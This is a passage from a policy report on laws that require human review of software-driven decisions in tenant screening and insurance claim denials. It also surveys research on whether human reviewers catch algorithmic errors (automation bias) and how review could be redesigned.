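Landlords' most concrete objection is the cost of waiting. Tessa's flat earns about $50 a day, so holding it for a 30-day reinvestigation would cost $1,500, and holding it until day 46 would cost $2,300. A landlord with one flat and a mortgage could hardly afford that, and the next applicant also needs a home.

The cost of holding a flat empty is a good argument against making landlords wait for the screening company, but a weaker one against giving applicants a short time to respond. Holding a flat for five business days costs the landlord about $350, and a review doesn't always require holding it. In Portland, Oregon, refused applicants have 30 days to appeal, and those who win are prequalified for the landlord's other vacancies for three months. This helps little if the landlord owns only one flat, but it removes most of the cost for a company with thousands.

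The other worry is that case-by-case review exposes landlords to claims of unequal treatment. In *HUD Announces Key Fair Housing Updates*, the National Apartment Association, which represents landlords, asks HUD to allow clear rules about which convictions count and to end what it calls the "individualized assessment requirement". It also wants applicants to have less time to dispute inaccurate information.

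Advocates reply that a landlord can ask every applicant the same questions about how old the record is, how serious it was and what has changed, then write down the reasons for each decision, even if the decisions differ. New Jersey's list of factors works roughly like this. This approach reduces the risk but does not remove it, because two managers can still weigh the same facts differently. However, a fixed rule can lead to a disparate-impact claim.

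The request for a shorter dispute period has more merit, provided the landlord hands over the report with the refusal. Two or three days are enough for a renter to find a court record and email it, but not if she has to wait eight days for her file.

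## Laws that require a human reviewer

Philadelphia's rules on refusing renters apply whether or not the landlord used software. Other laws address automated decisions directly and require a person to take part. In health insurance, most of these laws require a clinician to act before a denial goes out, without the patient having to ask. Laws that cover many sectors mostly let people request a human review after the decision.

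| Law | Trigger | When a person must act | What the reviewer must do or have | Main gaps | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage rule, 42 CFR 422.566(d) | The plan expects to refuse care as not medically necessary | Before the denial | A licence and relevant expertise | Denials on other grounds | CMS |
| California SB 1120 | A decision on medical necessity | Before the denial | Consider the patient's record and the treating clinician's recommendation | Self-insured employer plans, Medicare Advantage | State health insurance regulators |
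| Colorado SB 26-189 | A refusal or much worse terms, materially influenced by software | On request | Authority to change the result, training, access to the evidence | Most insurers and health organisations | The attorney general alone |
| California privacy rules | A significant decision without real human involvement | On request, if the business offers an appeal instead of an opt-out | Authority to overturn the decision | Smaller businesses, insurance | The state privacy agency and attorney general |
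| EU GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision with serious effects | Usually on request | Authority and competence to change the result | Decisions with meaningful human involvement | Data protection authorities and courts |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | On request | The Act gives no detailed standard | Decisions with meaningful human involvement | The data protection regulator and courts |

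### A clinician before the denial

If a Medicare Advantage plan expects to refuse all or part of a request on medical-necessity grounds, 42 CFR 422.566(d) requires a doctor or other suitable health professional who knows Medicare's coverage criteria to review the request before the plan issues its decision. The reviewer must also have a current, unrestricted licence, according to FindLaw's copy of the section, *§ 42.422.566 Organization determinations*. In April 2023, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services revised the section to require expertise appropriate to the requested service, according to the rule as quoted by Intellicure, a health software company.

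This requirement ensures that the reviewer is qualified, but a qualified reviewer can still be careless. A doctor took part in the decision to deny Frances Walter coverage and cited the software's estimate as a reason. Medicare's separate rule on coverage criteria places tighter limits on what the reviewing doctor can rely on.

California's SB 1120 has applied since 1 January 2025, according to Proskauer's *This New Year, California Imposes Guardrails on the Use of AI*. Under California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), software can approve a request but can't "deny, delay, or modify" care on medical-necessity grounds. Only a licensed doctor or another competent professional can do that, and they must first consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances.

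SB 1120 doesn't define "delay", which could cause disputes. Under a sorting model like UnitedHealthcare's, the requests that go to staff would presumably wait longer, and a patient could argue that the software delayed the care. The insurer would answer that the delay came from the human review, which the law requires.

The section that SB 1120 amended also contains less noticed protections. When an insurer denies a request, its letter to the doctor must name the professional responsible and give a direct telephone number. An insurer also can't cut off ongoing care until the treating clinician knows about the decision and has agreed to a suitable care plan. If Ruth had a state-regulated policy in California, her insurer would need her clinician's agreement to such a plan before ending her rehabilitation.

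Regulators can fine an insurer that breaks these rules, and a wilful violation by a health plan is a crime. SB 1120 applies to Medicaid plans only if the state obtains any federal approval it needs.

### What other states require

Arizona, Connecticut, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed laws in 2025 limiting the use of AI in health insurance denials, according to Pluribus News' *New laws curb AI use in health insurance denials*. Becker's lists seven more in *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026*. *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) adds one from Indiana and a second from Maryland. The laws are worded differently, and those differences could decide the outcome of a case.

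| State | In force | Role of the human reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Already | A "clinical peer" must make any medical-necessity denial |
| Texas | 2025 | A person must oversee any denial |
| Washington | 11 June 2026 | A licensed professional must make the denial after considering the patient's record |
| Iowa | 1 July 2026 | A qualified reviewer or clinical peer must make the denial; AI can do the first review |
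| Alabama | 1 October 2026 | AI can't decide alone |
| Utah | 1 January 2027 | The reviewer must use independent medical judgement |
| Georgia | 1 January 2027 | A clinical peer must take part, and AI can't supersede that person's judgement |
| Colorado (HB 26-1139) | 1 January 2027 | A competent professional must review and approve the denial |

The Illinois entry comes from KFF, and the Texas entry from the National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform*. The details for Washington, Iowa, Utah and Georgia come from the National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026).

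A former Cigna doctor described signing 50 denials in ten seconds. Where the law only bars AI from being the "sole" basis for a denial, an insurer can argue that the doctor's signature made it a joint decision. That argument is much weaker in California and Washington, where the reviewer must consider the patient's history, because nobody can consider 50 histories in ten seconds. Utah's requirement of independent judgement addresses automation bias most directly, but compliance may be the hardest to prove because it depends on what the reviewer was thinking.

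Washington's and Iowa's rules also apply to prior authorization, but Cigna's PxDx system denied claims after treatment. California's law covers reviews done after treatment and applies to any "algorithm, or other software tool", which should include a fixed list of codes.

Whether the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1139* (2026) covers fixed lists depends on its definition of an AI system, which it takes from a numbered paragraph of another statute. Colorado rewrote that statute the same year, and the paragraph now defines "automated decision-making technology", a broad term for software that uses personal data to produce scores, recommendations or other output for a decision. If courts follow the reference literally, the bill would probably cover PxDx.

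Some of the newer laws also require insurers to disclose information about their denials. Washington insurers must tell the patient and the doctor the credentials and specialty of the clinician who oversaw a denial, and must report each year the percentage of prior authorization denials made with the help of AI. Maryland insurers must report every quarter how many denials they issued and whether they used AI or other software, according to Silverboard and colleagues. Regulators have had hardly any such counts until now, though the reports won't show whether the denials were right.

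Most of these laws cover only medical-necessity denials. If Ruth's policy had a flat 14-day limit, software in most states could therefore refuse to cover her day 15 without human review. Indiana and Illinois have also passed laws on "downcoding", in which an insurer replaces the code on a bill with a cheaper one. Indiana bars insurers from downcoding based on AI output alone, without a professional's review of the medical record. Illinois will require a person to make or review every downcoding decision from January 2028.

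### The insurers' pledge and the regulators' bulletin

In 2025 many health insurers pledged that medical professionals would review prior authorization denials involving clinical issues, KFF reports. The pledge could help people in self-insured employer plans, which state laws mostly can't regulate. But it doesn't cover claims denied after treatment, and patients can't legally enforce it. It also doesn't clearly go beyond what insurers already claimed to do, since Cigna had doctors signing its PxDx denials years earlier.

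The National Association of Insurance Commissioners adopted a model bulletin on AI in 2023, and at least 25 states had issued guidance based on it by April 2026. The bulletin applies to home and motor insurance as well as health, so it covers Daniel's storm claim. Insurers must have written policies and controls for their AI systems, and regulators can ask for information about the systems and their results. The bulletin treats human involvement as one factor in managing risk, but it doesn't entitle Daniel to have a person, let alone an engineer, reconsider his claim.

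### Colorado's law for every sector

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027 in areas including housing, insurance, jobs and lending. It covers software whose output is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking people. Unlike the California and European privacy rules, it can apply even if a person made the final decision.

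After a refusal, the business has 30 days to describe the decision and the software's part in it. The applicant can then ask for instructions on correcting the data and for "meaningful human review". The reviewer must be trained and have authority to approve, change or override the decision. They must consider the relevant evidence available and must not "default to the system output". They also need enough information to understand the software's purpose, its limits and the main factors behind its output.

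This is one of the fullest legal definitions of human review, and it would rule out the answer Mary Louis received, that the building's managers couldn't override the outcome. But it doesn't specify how long a review should take, and a business has to offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which the Act doesn't define.

The Colorado Department of Law (2026) proposed rules that would clarify both points, releasing them on 11 August (Byte Back, 2026). Where feasible, the reviewer would have to be independent of the person who made the decision, not be that person's subordinate, and work without help from the software, according to the law firm Seyfarth. MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* describes a presumption that review is required when a decision severely and irreversibly denies someone a basic human need. Refusing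 someone a flat might not qualify if they can find another.

Businesses and consumer groups disagreed about these rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, argued in *Colorado ADMT Comments* that the test should be whether a person can override the software, "not whether they routinely do so". The Chamber is right that few overrides don't prove a lack of review, since a manager who accepts 98 of 100 recommendations may have checked them all and found 98 correct. But a manager who never opened a file could accept just as many, so the power to override isn't good evidence of a review. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules in October.

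#### Insurers and landlords

The Act lists insurance as a covered area but exempts most of it. An insurer subject to Colorado's existing law on algorithms and unfair discrimination counts as compliant in its insurance business. Health insurers and their contractors are also exempt from most of the Act because the federal health privacy law, HIPAA, covers them. HB 26-1139 provides much of the missing protection for health insurance, but a Colorado homeowner who receives a low estimate from software has no comparable right.

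Landlords have no such exemption, and the Act doesn't exclude small ones. If Tessa lived in Colorado and her landlord relied on a screening score, she could learn which program produced it and where its data came from, then ask for a person to reconsider the decision. The screening company would have to give the landlord instructions for human review where applicable.

The landlord could still wait until day 30 to send her the explanation, four weeks after the next applicant signed the lease, and the Act doesn't make anyone hold the flat. It also doesn't require anyone to correct "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations", so she could get the eviction record corrected but couldn't insist on a new score.

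#### Enforcement and the lawsuit

Only the attorney general can enforce these rights. Before 2030, a business normally gets 60 days to fix a violation if the attorney general thinks a fix is possible, but a knowing or repeated violation can lead to immediate penalties. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, according to Snell & Wilmer's *Colorado's Three-Front AI Healthcare Landscape Has Shifted* (2026). The legislature provided $46,190 for the first year, assuming the department would need two-fifths of one extra employee. That seems very little for a law covering most important decisions about people in Colorado, so individual renters will probably get little help.

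Enforcement may also start late. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in April 2026 over the 2024 law that this Act replaces, and that enforcement was suspended as of October. The lawsuit doesn't affect HB 26-1139, according to Snell & Wilmer.

The department published a revised draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. It kept the January start date but told businesses it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while they adapted. Crenshaw (2026) responded for the Chamber in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this promise doesn't bind the department, and asked for at least 12 months after the final rules.

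### California's choice between an opt-out and an appeal

Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that California's privacy regulations on automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's Act. They cover decisions about housing, lending, education, work and healthcare. A business must generally let people opt out of the software, unless it offers an appeal to a person with authority to overturn the decision.

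A renter opts out before the decision, so the landlord has to assess her in some other way from the start. An appeal comes after the refusal, when the flat may already be let. A landlord with many applicants would probably prefer to offer appeals, because most refused applicants won't use them.

The rules apply only when software replaces or nearly replaces a human decision. They don't cover a decision if a person knows how to interpret the software's output, considers it along with other relevant information and has authority to change the result. The privacy law doesn't apply to most small landlords. It also exempts many uses of consumer reports that the Fair Credit Reporting Act regulates, which may exclude much ordinary tenant screening. Insurance isn't on the list of covered decisions.

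### Europe and Britain

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits companies from making decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on a person solely by automated means, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to health data. According to guidance from European data protection authorities, token human involvement isn't enough to avoid Article 22, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

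National laws can add exceptions. Germany allows an insurer to grant a claim automatically. It also allows automated decisions that apply binding fee schedules for medical treatment. In that case, if the insurer pays less than the full claim, the customer can ask for a person to intervene.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for companies to use the word "solely" to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. A lender had refused a woman credit after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

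On that reasoning, if a landlord relied heavily on a screening company's score, a European renter could argue that the company made the decision. In the American case about Mikhail Arroyo, CoreLogic won largely because its customer had chosen the settings and refused him. The two courts applied very different laws, but both had to decide whether responsibility lies with the company that supplies the result or the one that acts on it.

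In February 2025 the same European court ruled on how much a company must explain about an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation she could understand of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might help. A refused renter, for example, would find it far more useful to be told that they would have passed without a 2021 debt than to be given a score. If the company claims a trade secret, a regulator or court must see the material and weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

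Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements, but not a right to a new decision. It applies only to systems the Act lists as high-risk. The list includes credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not home or motor claims. It doesn't mention private tenant screening.

The European Commission proposed changes to both the GDPR and the AI Act in November 2025. One would let a company use the contract exception to Article 22 of the GDPR even if a person could have made the decision. Another would postpone the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. Article 86 of the AI Act depends on the same high-risk categories, so a delay could weaken it in practice too.

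Britain loosened its rules in February 2026. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 now generally allows solely automated decisions, provided that the company tells the person about the decision and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest it. Tighter limits still apply to decisions that use health data or other sensitive information, so a British landlord has more freedom to automate than a health insurer. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations about what that means.

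### How ERISA limits the state laws

ERISA overrides state laws that "relate to" private employers' benefit plans. It makes an exception for state insurance laws, but a state can't treat an employer as an insurer just because it pays claims itself. Laws like SB 1120 therefore generally don't reach self-insured plans, and Illinois's downcoding law explicitly exempts them.

Monahan's review describes a way round this proposed by the law professor Jennifer Oliva. States would regulate the software as a product instead of regulating the health plan. Under a model Algorithm Validation Act, a vendor would have to prove that its coverage software works before selling it, and the state would keep monitoring it afterwards, much as federal regulators do with risky medical devices. Specialist state offices would employ data scientists and health researchers for this work. Vendors would have to disclose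 enough information for patients to appeal, and patients could sue.

She argues that ERISA doesn't override laws of general application, even if they affect benefit plans. States already regulate pharmacies and software that such plans use. *Rutledge* (2020), in which the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an Arkansas law on what drug-benefit companies pay pharmacies, supports her argument to some extent. *Gobeille* (2016) is less encouraging, because the Court held that Vermont couldn't make a self-insured plan's administrator report claims data. It reasoned that reporting was too central to running a plan, and deciding claims is surely more central.

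Oliva accepts that courts might rule against her on self-insured plans. According to Monahan, Oliva argues that the law would still apply to Medicaid plans, Medicare Advantage plans and insurance that employers buy. The claim about Medicare Advantage looks doubtful, since federal law overrides most state rules for those plans as well. Oliva writes in *How artificial intelligence controls your health insurance coverage*, republished by InsuranceNewsNet, that states generally can't regulate Medicare. She would presumably answer that a product law regulates the vendor, not the plan, but a court would have to accept that argument under two federal laws.

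Regulating vendors is also difficult in practice because insurers build some of these tools themselves. Cigna's own team created the PxDx list, and naviHealth belongs to the same group as UnitedHealthcare. A law aimed at vendors would need to cover in-house software without regulating the plan itself. Even so, testing a program before an insurer uses it could prevent errors that a hurried reviewer would miss, so the proposal has merit alongside a human-review rule.

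### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Congress could remove some of these protections. In 2025, Republicans tried and failed to ban state AI regulation for ten years. That December, President Trump issued an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. An executive order can't override those laws by itself, as the National Health Law Program points out, but the threat of a lawsuit may make states more cautious.

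The administration's later legislative framework asks Congress to override "cumbersome" state AI laws while preserving general consumer protection laws, according to KFF. Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a July 2026 federal proposal mentioned Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed.

It isn't clear which side of that line a human-review law would fall on. Washington's rule that only a licensed professional can deny care is a traditional insurance rule, and a state could write it without mentioning AI. The state's requirements for auditing AI tools look much more like AI regulation. States worried about a federal override could put the rule on who may deny care in a separate section, so that it survives if the rest is overridden.

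### One national rule

The strongest reason for a national rule is that Congress can regulate the self-insured and Medicare Advantage plans that states mostly can't. Two neighbours with cards from the same insurer would then have the same right to a clinician's decision. One rule would also be easier for patients to understand and cheaper for insurers to follow. Oliva suggests that insurers might come to support a single federal standard, perhaps run by the Food and Drug Administration, if the alternative is a different rule in each state.

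Congress might replace strong state laws with a weak federal one. KFF warns that the government's deregulatory agenda could lead to lax oversight, and notes that a recent federal proposal would drop some transparency requirements for health software. Californians would be worse off if Congress replaced SB 1120 with a rule that only banned denials based solely on AI. States can also update their laws faster than Congress as the software changes, and their different approaches may show which rules work.

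A federal minimum that states could exceed would avoid most of this. Congress took that approach to insurance appeals in the Affordable Care Act. Insurers would still face different rules in different states, so they would save less, but every patient would have some protection. The Department of Labor might be able to start with employer plans without Congress, because it has authority to interpret ERISA's requirement of a "full and fair review". It could require a clinician to read the patient's records before a plan denies a claim on medical-necessity grounds.

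## Whether human reviewers correct the software

Requiring a clinician to read the records before a denial helps patients only if the clinician notices the software's errors. Nobody seems to have published an experiment testing whether insurance reviewers do. The closest evidence comes from studies of doctors diagnosing fictional patients, landlords reading mock screening reports, and professionals choosing between job or loan applicants.

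### Doctors given wrong advice

In the summer of 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could choose to consult suggestions from ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions. Those doctors averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

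That gap is an average over all six patients, although only three came with bad advice. If both groups of doctors did equally well on the other three, the planted errors lowered scores by about 28 points on each affected patient. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether these doctors would have done better alone.

Radiologists did much worse in an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82%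 and 46%.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate. In 7% of the assisted estimates, bad AI advice led an expert to change a right answer to a wrong one. This figure can't be compared with the radiologists' much larger ones because it is a share of all assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right. The experts were also more accurate overall with the AI than without it, so a program can improve the average decision even if the person checking it misses many of its mistakes.

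### Landlords and a risk score

*Which Information Matters?* (So, 2022) tested 209 self-described landlords recruited through Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each judged 25 simulated reports, ten of which showed an eviction record. One group saw only that a record existed. A second saw the details, such as whether a judge had dismissed the case. The third saw a risk score of low, mid or high, and had to click a link to see the details.

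The table shows how often landlords accepted applicants with eviction records, sometimes with a deposit. The percentages are worked out from the odds in So's regression.

| What the landlord saw | Case dismissed, settled or unresolved | Court ruled against the tenant |
|---|---|---|
| A record exists | 74% | 73% |
| Full details | 74% | 68% |
| Risk score, details one click away | 65% | 42% |

Tessa, the renter with the dismissed eviction case, would belong in the first column. Telling landlords that a case like hers had been dismissed or settled, or had no outcome yet, did not change how often they accepted the applicant. About half of the landlords who explained their approach in written comments said they refused or penalised applicants with any eviction record.

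The score had a larger effect, especially on applicants who had lost in court. So's explanation, automation bias, is only partly convincing. The high scores reflected a real difference between the records, so a landlord who followed them wasn't necessarily making a mistake. The nine-point drop for cases like Tessa's could be due to chance. The format also showed a score while hiding the details, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. It does show that landlords react strongly to a score and make little use of the facts behind it, which fits what advocates told Wu and colleagues.

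Nearly nine in ten of these landlords managed ten or fewer homes. They also had to spend at least a minute on each report, which a busy leasing office might not do.

### Professionals who departed from the software

Some reviewers often ignore the software and still fail to correct it. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, for a job or a loan. About a third worked alone, a third had advice from a program that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from one that favoured men and Germans.

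The professionals often went against the program's advice. Even when it graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. But they followed the discriminatory program as readily as the fair one. Professionals working without a program slightly favoured women, and the discriminatory program turned this into a preference for men. An insurer that cites frequent overrides as proof of careful review would therefore need to show that its reviewers override the program when it is wrong.

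A randomised field trial in child protection, with a sample of 4,681, had a better result. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) gave workers real-time algorithmic support in deciding which reports to investigate. Children's hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21%. The workers shifted their investigations towards children at greater risk without following the predictions mechanically, and Grimon and Mills calculate that people and software together would outperform software alone.

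This trial deserves considerable weight because it measured real harm rather than scores on invented cases. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) also found much weaker automation bias when experts did tasks from their own work than when online workers judged subjects they had no stake in. The mammogram study is a large exception. Child-protection workers may also have an advantage over insurance reviewers, because their agency wants them to find the children at risk.

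### Why reviewers miss errors

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first figure or answer a person sees. In the pathology experiment, the AI's estimate influenced the expert's final answer almost as much as the expert's own earlier estimate did. If the two had equal weight, an expert who first estimated 20% and then saw the AI's 40% would end up at 30%. A 14-day forecast could similarly pull the reviewer of Ruth's case toward its figure.

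Time pressure made the pathologists rely more on the AI. It didn't make them switch from right to wrong answers more often, but when they did switch, their estimates were further from the truth.

A summary can also hide the record that would reveal the mistake. So's third group could see the details with one click, but even a little extra work can matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI and corrected fewer wrong ones when correcting took extra effort. An insurance reviewer faces the same problem when approving a denial takes one click but reversing it requires writing a paragraph.

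There is less evidence about fear of sanctions. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of their participants, who wanted clearer guidance on when to override the software. They also saw themselves as representing their employer and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines. This is closer to loyalty than to fear, but the effect on an applicant may be the same. Staff targets like those reported at naviHealth would add to the pressure on reviewers.

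Reviewers outside their specialty are even less well placed to correct the software. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites research in which non-specialists and junior trainees agreed with wrong AI output more often than specialists did. People also deferred more when the output was harder to check. A general practitioner reviewing a request for a rare cancer drug has both problems, because they may lack the knowledge to check the recommendation.

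### Green's case against oversight rules

If reviewers miss this much, a law that relies on them might make matters worse. Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), after surveying 41 policies on human oversight from around the world. His argument has three steps:

1. People can't reliably do what the policies ask. They accept bad advice, and when they reject advice they often do so wrongly. In several US jurisdictions, judges regularly overrode recommendations to release defendants, so more people stayed in jail.
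2. The promise of oversight makes a flawed program seem safe enough to use. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a program called COMPAS, which predicts reoffending, when sentencing. The court was worried about errors and bias, but relied on judges' discretion to deal with them.
3. Blame moves from the officials who chose the program to the employee who signed the decision, even though that employee can't change how the program works.

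Green concludes that if a program needs frequent overrides, the agency should improve it or stop using it. He would require agencies to justify each program in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to get public approval before using the program.

The second and third steps describe health insurance rather well. When insurers say that doctors make every denial, people argue about whether a particular doctor was careful instead of whether anyone should have used a 16.6-day forecast to end Frances Walter's cover.

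The first step is less of a problem under some newer laws. The judges could override in either direction, and often chose the harsher outcome. Under a law like California's SB 1120, which requires a clinician only for denials, a careless reviewer can leave a wrong denial in place but can't undo an automatic approval.

Green's remedy would also be hard to apply to private insurers or landlords, because the public has no say over their software. Medicare could demand similar evidence from the private plans it pays, and ministers or state regulators could demand it from the insurers they license.

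Those who favour redesign reply that the evidence shows only that badly organised review fails, not that review itself does. The child-protection trial supports them, and Green himself cites a child-welfare programme in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's EU Policy Lab, proposes guidelines on when to override, continuous monitoring of outcomes, and feedback to reviewers on their performance. The proposals are sensible, but the Commission's experiment didn't test them. On either view, Green seems right to demand evidence before anyone relies on the reviewer.

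### Tests of redesigned review

The best-supported redesign is to have reviewers decide before they see the software's answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance on the software. It also notes that explaining the answer helps when checking it is easier than doing the task from scratch, but can otherwise increase over-reliance.

Reviewers who decide before seeing the software's output can still be misled if they can then change their decision. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after using AI. Sixty-five became more accurate and 26 less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the remaining students did, so the students didn't seem able to tell when it had made them less accurate. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic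 Diseases*, doctors also answered before seeing the AI's output. When that output was biased, their second answers were often no better and sometimes worse, and showing them the AI's reasoning didn't fix this.

An insurer could record the reviewer's first answer and send any disagreement with the software to a second clinician. This would keep the reviewer from changing a correct answer to match the software, but it would take longer than confirming a recommendation, and saving time is one of the main reasons insurers buy the software.

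Warnings about particular cases also worked in one trial. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors trained in AI six fictional cases with ChatGPT's suggestions, three of which were wrong. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each suggestion, based on scores from three other AI models. Their reasoning scores were 7.6 points higher than the other group's (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

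The trial can't show which of the two cues helped, and the true benefit could be small. A traffic light also needs a separate source of judgement about each case. Three models that all learned from an insurer's past denials might agree and still be wrong.

Nobody seems to have tested compulsory written reasons or random audits on insurance or housing reviewers. So's study required all landlords to write at least 50 words about their criteria, so it had no comparison group without the requirement. The experiment with 2,784 people suggests that the effect of requiring written reasons depends heavily on which decisions need them. If reviewers had to justify each departure from the software, every correction would take more work. Requiring reasons for each denial instead would add that work to the decision that can hurt the patient.

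The evidence for random audits is indirect. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, and an audit increases accountability if the reviewer doesn't know which files the auditor will check. An insurer could also plant a few recommendations it knows are wrong and count how many the reviewers catch. That would directly measure how often reviewers correct the software, without waiting for patients to appeal.

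### How many errors a reviewer has time to catch

Even a well-designed review fails if there are too many files. The number of errors a reviewer catches is roughly:

*files reviewed × software's error rate × share of errors the reviewer notices*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an insurer's software proposes 120 denials a day and 10% of them, or 12, are wrong. One doctor has seven hours, or 420 minutes, to review them. Reading a file properly takes 20 minutes and catches 75% of the errors, which is generous compared with the radiologists' results. Skimming takes 3.5 minutes and catches 15%.

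| Arrangement | Wrong proposals per day | Caught | Wrong denials sent out |
|---|---|---|---|
| One doctor skims all 120 files | 12 | 1.8 | 10.2 |
| One doctor reads 21 random files and signs the rest | 12 | 1.6 | 10.4 |
| One doctor reads 21 files that a warning system picks, containing half the errors | 12 | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| Six doctors read every file | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Software's error rate falls to 5%, one doctor skims | 6 | 0.9 | 5.1 |

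A doctor who reads 21 of the 120 files carefully catches slightly fewer errors than one who skims, because the other 99 denials go out unread. Halving the software's error rate prevents more wrong denials than the warning system does, which supports Green's view that fixing the program should come first. Only hiring five more doctors would prevent more of them. One doctor would finish all 120 files in under two and a half minutes at the 1.2 seconds per claim reported for Cigna's PxDx.

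The insurer could instead approve every request that the doctor has no time to read. It would then wrongly deny about one request every two days, but would pay for about 89 requests a day that it had good grounds to refuse. Insurers will resist that, and the cost would eventually raise premiums.

Claims adjusters in home and motor insurance may have less time to review each claim. TechSpot, citing federal labour statistics, reports that employment of claims adjusters fell by 21% between May 2025 and May 2026. If the number of claims needing a person stayed the same, each remaining adjuster would have about 27% more of them. Software may have taken over enough simple claims to offset this, but the employment figures can't show whether it has.

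### What experiments can't show about an insurer's own reviewers

The doctors and radiologists in these experiments had no employer who gained when they accepted a wrong answer, and Gaudeul and colleagues paid their professionals more for choosing applicants who performed well. An insurance reviewer's employer, by contrast, loses money on a wrong approval and saves money on a wrong denial. A wrong approval may also come up in an audit, while a wrong denial usually goes unnoticed unless the patient appeals, so the reviewer may hear about wrong approvals far more often. An experiment that rewards accuracy can't measure how this affects a reviewer's judgement over several years.

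The experiments also used unusually bad advice. The mammogram suggestions were wrong in 30% of the later cases, and the planted errors affected half of the fictional patients. A reviewer who meets an error only once in ten files may stop looking for them. But a licensed doctor deciding a real patient's care may be more careful than a volunteer with an invented one, so the experiments could either overstate or understate how often reviewers catch errors.

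Insurers' records might partly answer this question, but *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), notes that many insurers don't document how accurate their models are. Overturn rates can't show overall accuracy either, because patients choose which denials to appeal. Researchers also can't assume that reviewers working without AI decide correctly. A related Stanford HAI brief, *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance*, cites evidence that people and simpler algorithms both get many claim decisions wrong.

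An insurer could run a more useful experiment by hiding the software's recommendation from a random half of its reviewers. Independent clinicians would then judge the same files without knowing what anyone had decided. The difference between the two groups of reviewers would show how much the software influences them. If the reviewers who never saw the recommendation still denied far more care than the independent clinicians, something else would have to be the cause, perhaps the insurer's guidelines, training or incentives.

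## The evidence that gets a decision re-examined

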